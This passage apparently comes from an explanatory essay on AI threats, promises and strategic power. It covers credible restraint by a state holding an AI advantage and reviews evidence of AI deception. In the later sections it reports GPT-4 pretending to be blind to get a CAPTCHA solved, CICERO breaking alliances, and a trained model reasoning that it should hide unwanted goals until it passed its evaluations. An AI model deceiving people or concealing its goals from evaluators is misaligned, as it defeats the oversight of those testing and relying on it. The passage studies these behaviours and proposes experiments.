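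The United States may only have to reduce the fear enough to prevent a war. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 40% chance that it would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. The rival's overall risk is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 12%. If a preventive war would certainly remove the risk, but would do a tenth as much harm to the rival as losing its independence, the rival should attack only when the risk is above 10%. Reducing the last estimate from 40% to 30% would lower the overall risk to 9%, which would be enough to prevent the war.

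Patell and Guest see two main difficulties in making a promise of restraint believable, one of which is that losses that look large today may look trivial to a much more powerful state. Alice's deposit only had to exceed the $500 that pressing the button would cost her, but the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint has to exceed everything the state could gain by dominating its rivals. Even an aggressive government might accept losses to appear restrained until it had the advantage. Public promises may not create a large enough penalty, because American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to.

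The other difficulty is that governments change. If each new government had a 10% chance of being aggressive, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of the next five would be. Even a sincere government could therefore be unable to reassure others about its successors. Power might also change what the current leaders want.

For this reason, Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make it very difficult or impossible for the state to use its advantage in this way. They think that if the United States is certain to gain the advantage alone, making its restraint credible is hard and might require technical breakthroughs as well as major policy changes. It is easier when rivals are uncertain about American abilities and intentions. It is also easier when rivals expect to catch up, because the promise then has to hold only until they do.

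The power gap between states may lead to war even if the stronger state never makes a threat, because its rivals respond to what it could demand later. Rivals might also threaten to attack unless the stronger state slowed its AI development. This threat would face the same problem as one against an AI system that was still improving, because the stronger state would fear becoming weaker than its rivals if it slowed down and they did not.

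### What existing AI systems show

All four works are theoretical. Their numerical examples show which assumptions lead to which outcomes, but not how often an AI system would make a threat or carry one out. Salib and Goldstein do cite evidence that AI systems can already bluff, deceive people and break agreements.

The poker program Pluribus bluffed successfully against several opponents, and AlphaStar used feints in the strategy game StarCraft. A bluffed threat differs from a poker bluff because it misrepresents what the threatener will do rather than what cards a player holds. A poker player who is called has no threat to carry out, so Pluribus's success does not show what such a system would do after a target defied it.

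The AI system CICERO played Diplomacy, a game of alliances and betrayal, better than the average skilled human player, partly by persuading people to form alliances that it later broke. In Stockholm, by contrast, all ten partners whose explicit promises had won an investment kept their word. However, the Stockholm students were dividing real money and had not been told to beat anyone, while Diplomacy rewards a well-timed betrayal. CICERO's behaviour shows that an AI system can use promises strategically when doing so helps it win, but not how often the same system would keep its word in ordinary trade.

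Language models have also deceived people outside games. During safety testing, GPT-4 had to get a human worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to block computer programs. When the worker asked why it needed help, it pretended to be blind. In another study, the AI company Anthropic deliberately trained a version of its model Claude to have unwanted goals, and the model reasoned that it should hide them until it had passed its evaluations. That result shows what a model with such goals may do, but it is weak evidence of how often they would arise by accident, because the researchers put them there.

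A model that can tell it is in a scripted test may behave differently once people rely on it. The script may also leave it few options besides the one the researchers are looking for, so a high rate of deception or threats in the test need not mean a high rate in normal use.

Training on human writing makes it even harder to predict later agents' behavior from that of current ones. A model may have picked up the human habit of keeping promises and dropping threats, but also stories in which powerful machines break promises and carry out threats. Further training that rewards results could weaken the human habit if breaking promises or carrying out threats led to better results. Goldstein notes that such training can produce strategies its designers did not foresee. If it does, later agents might act more like the Alice who cares only about money than like the students in the experiments.

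None of these examples compares how a system treats strong and weak opponents, or members of its own group and outsiders. Researchers could have a model make the same demand in every trial, changing only whether the other party can retaliate. They could separately vary whether that party is a person, a copy of the model or a different model. The exchange would have to continue after a refusal to show which of the model's threats were bluffs.
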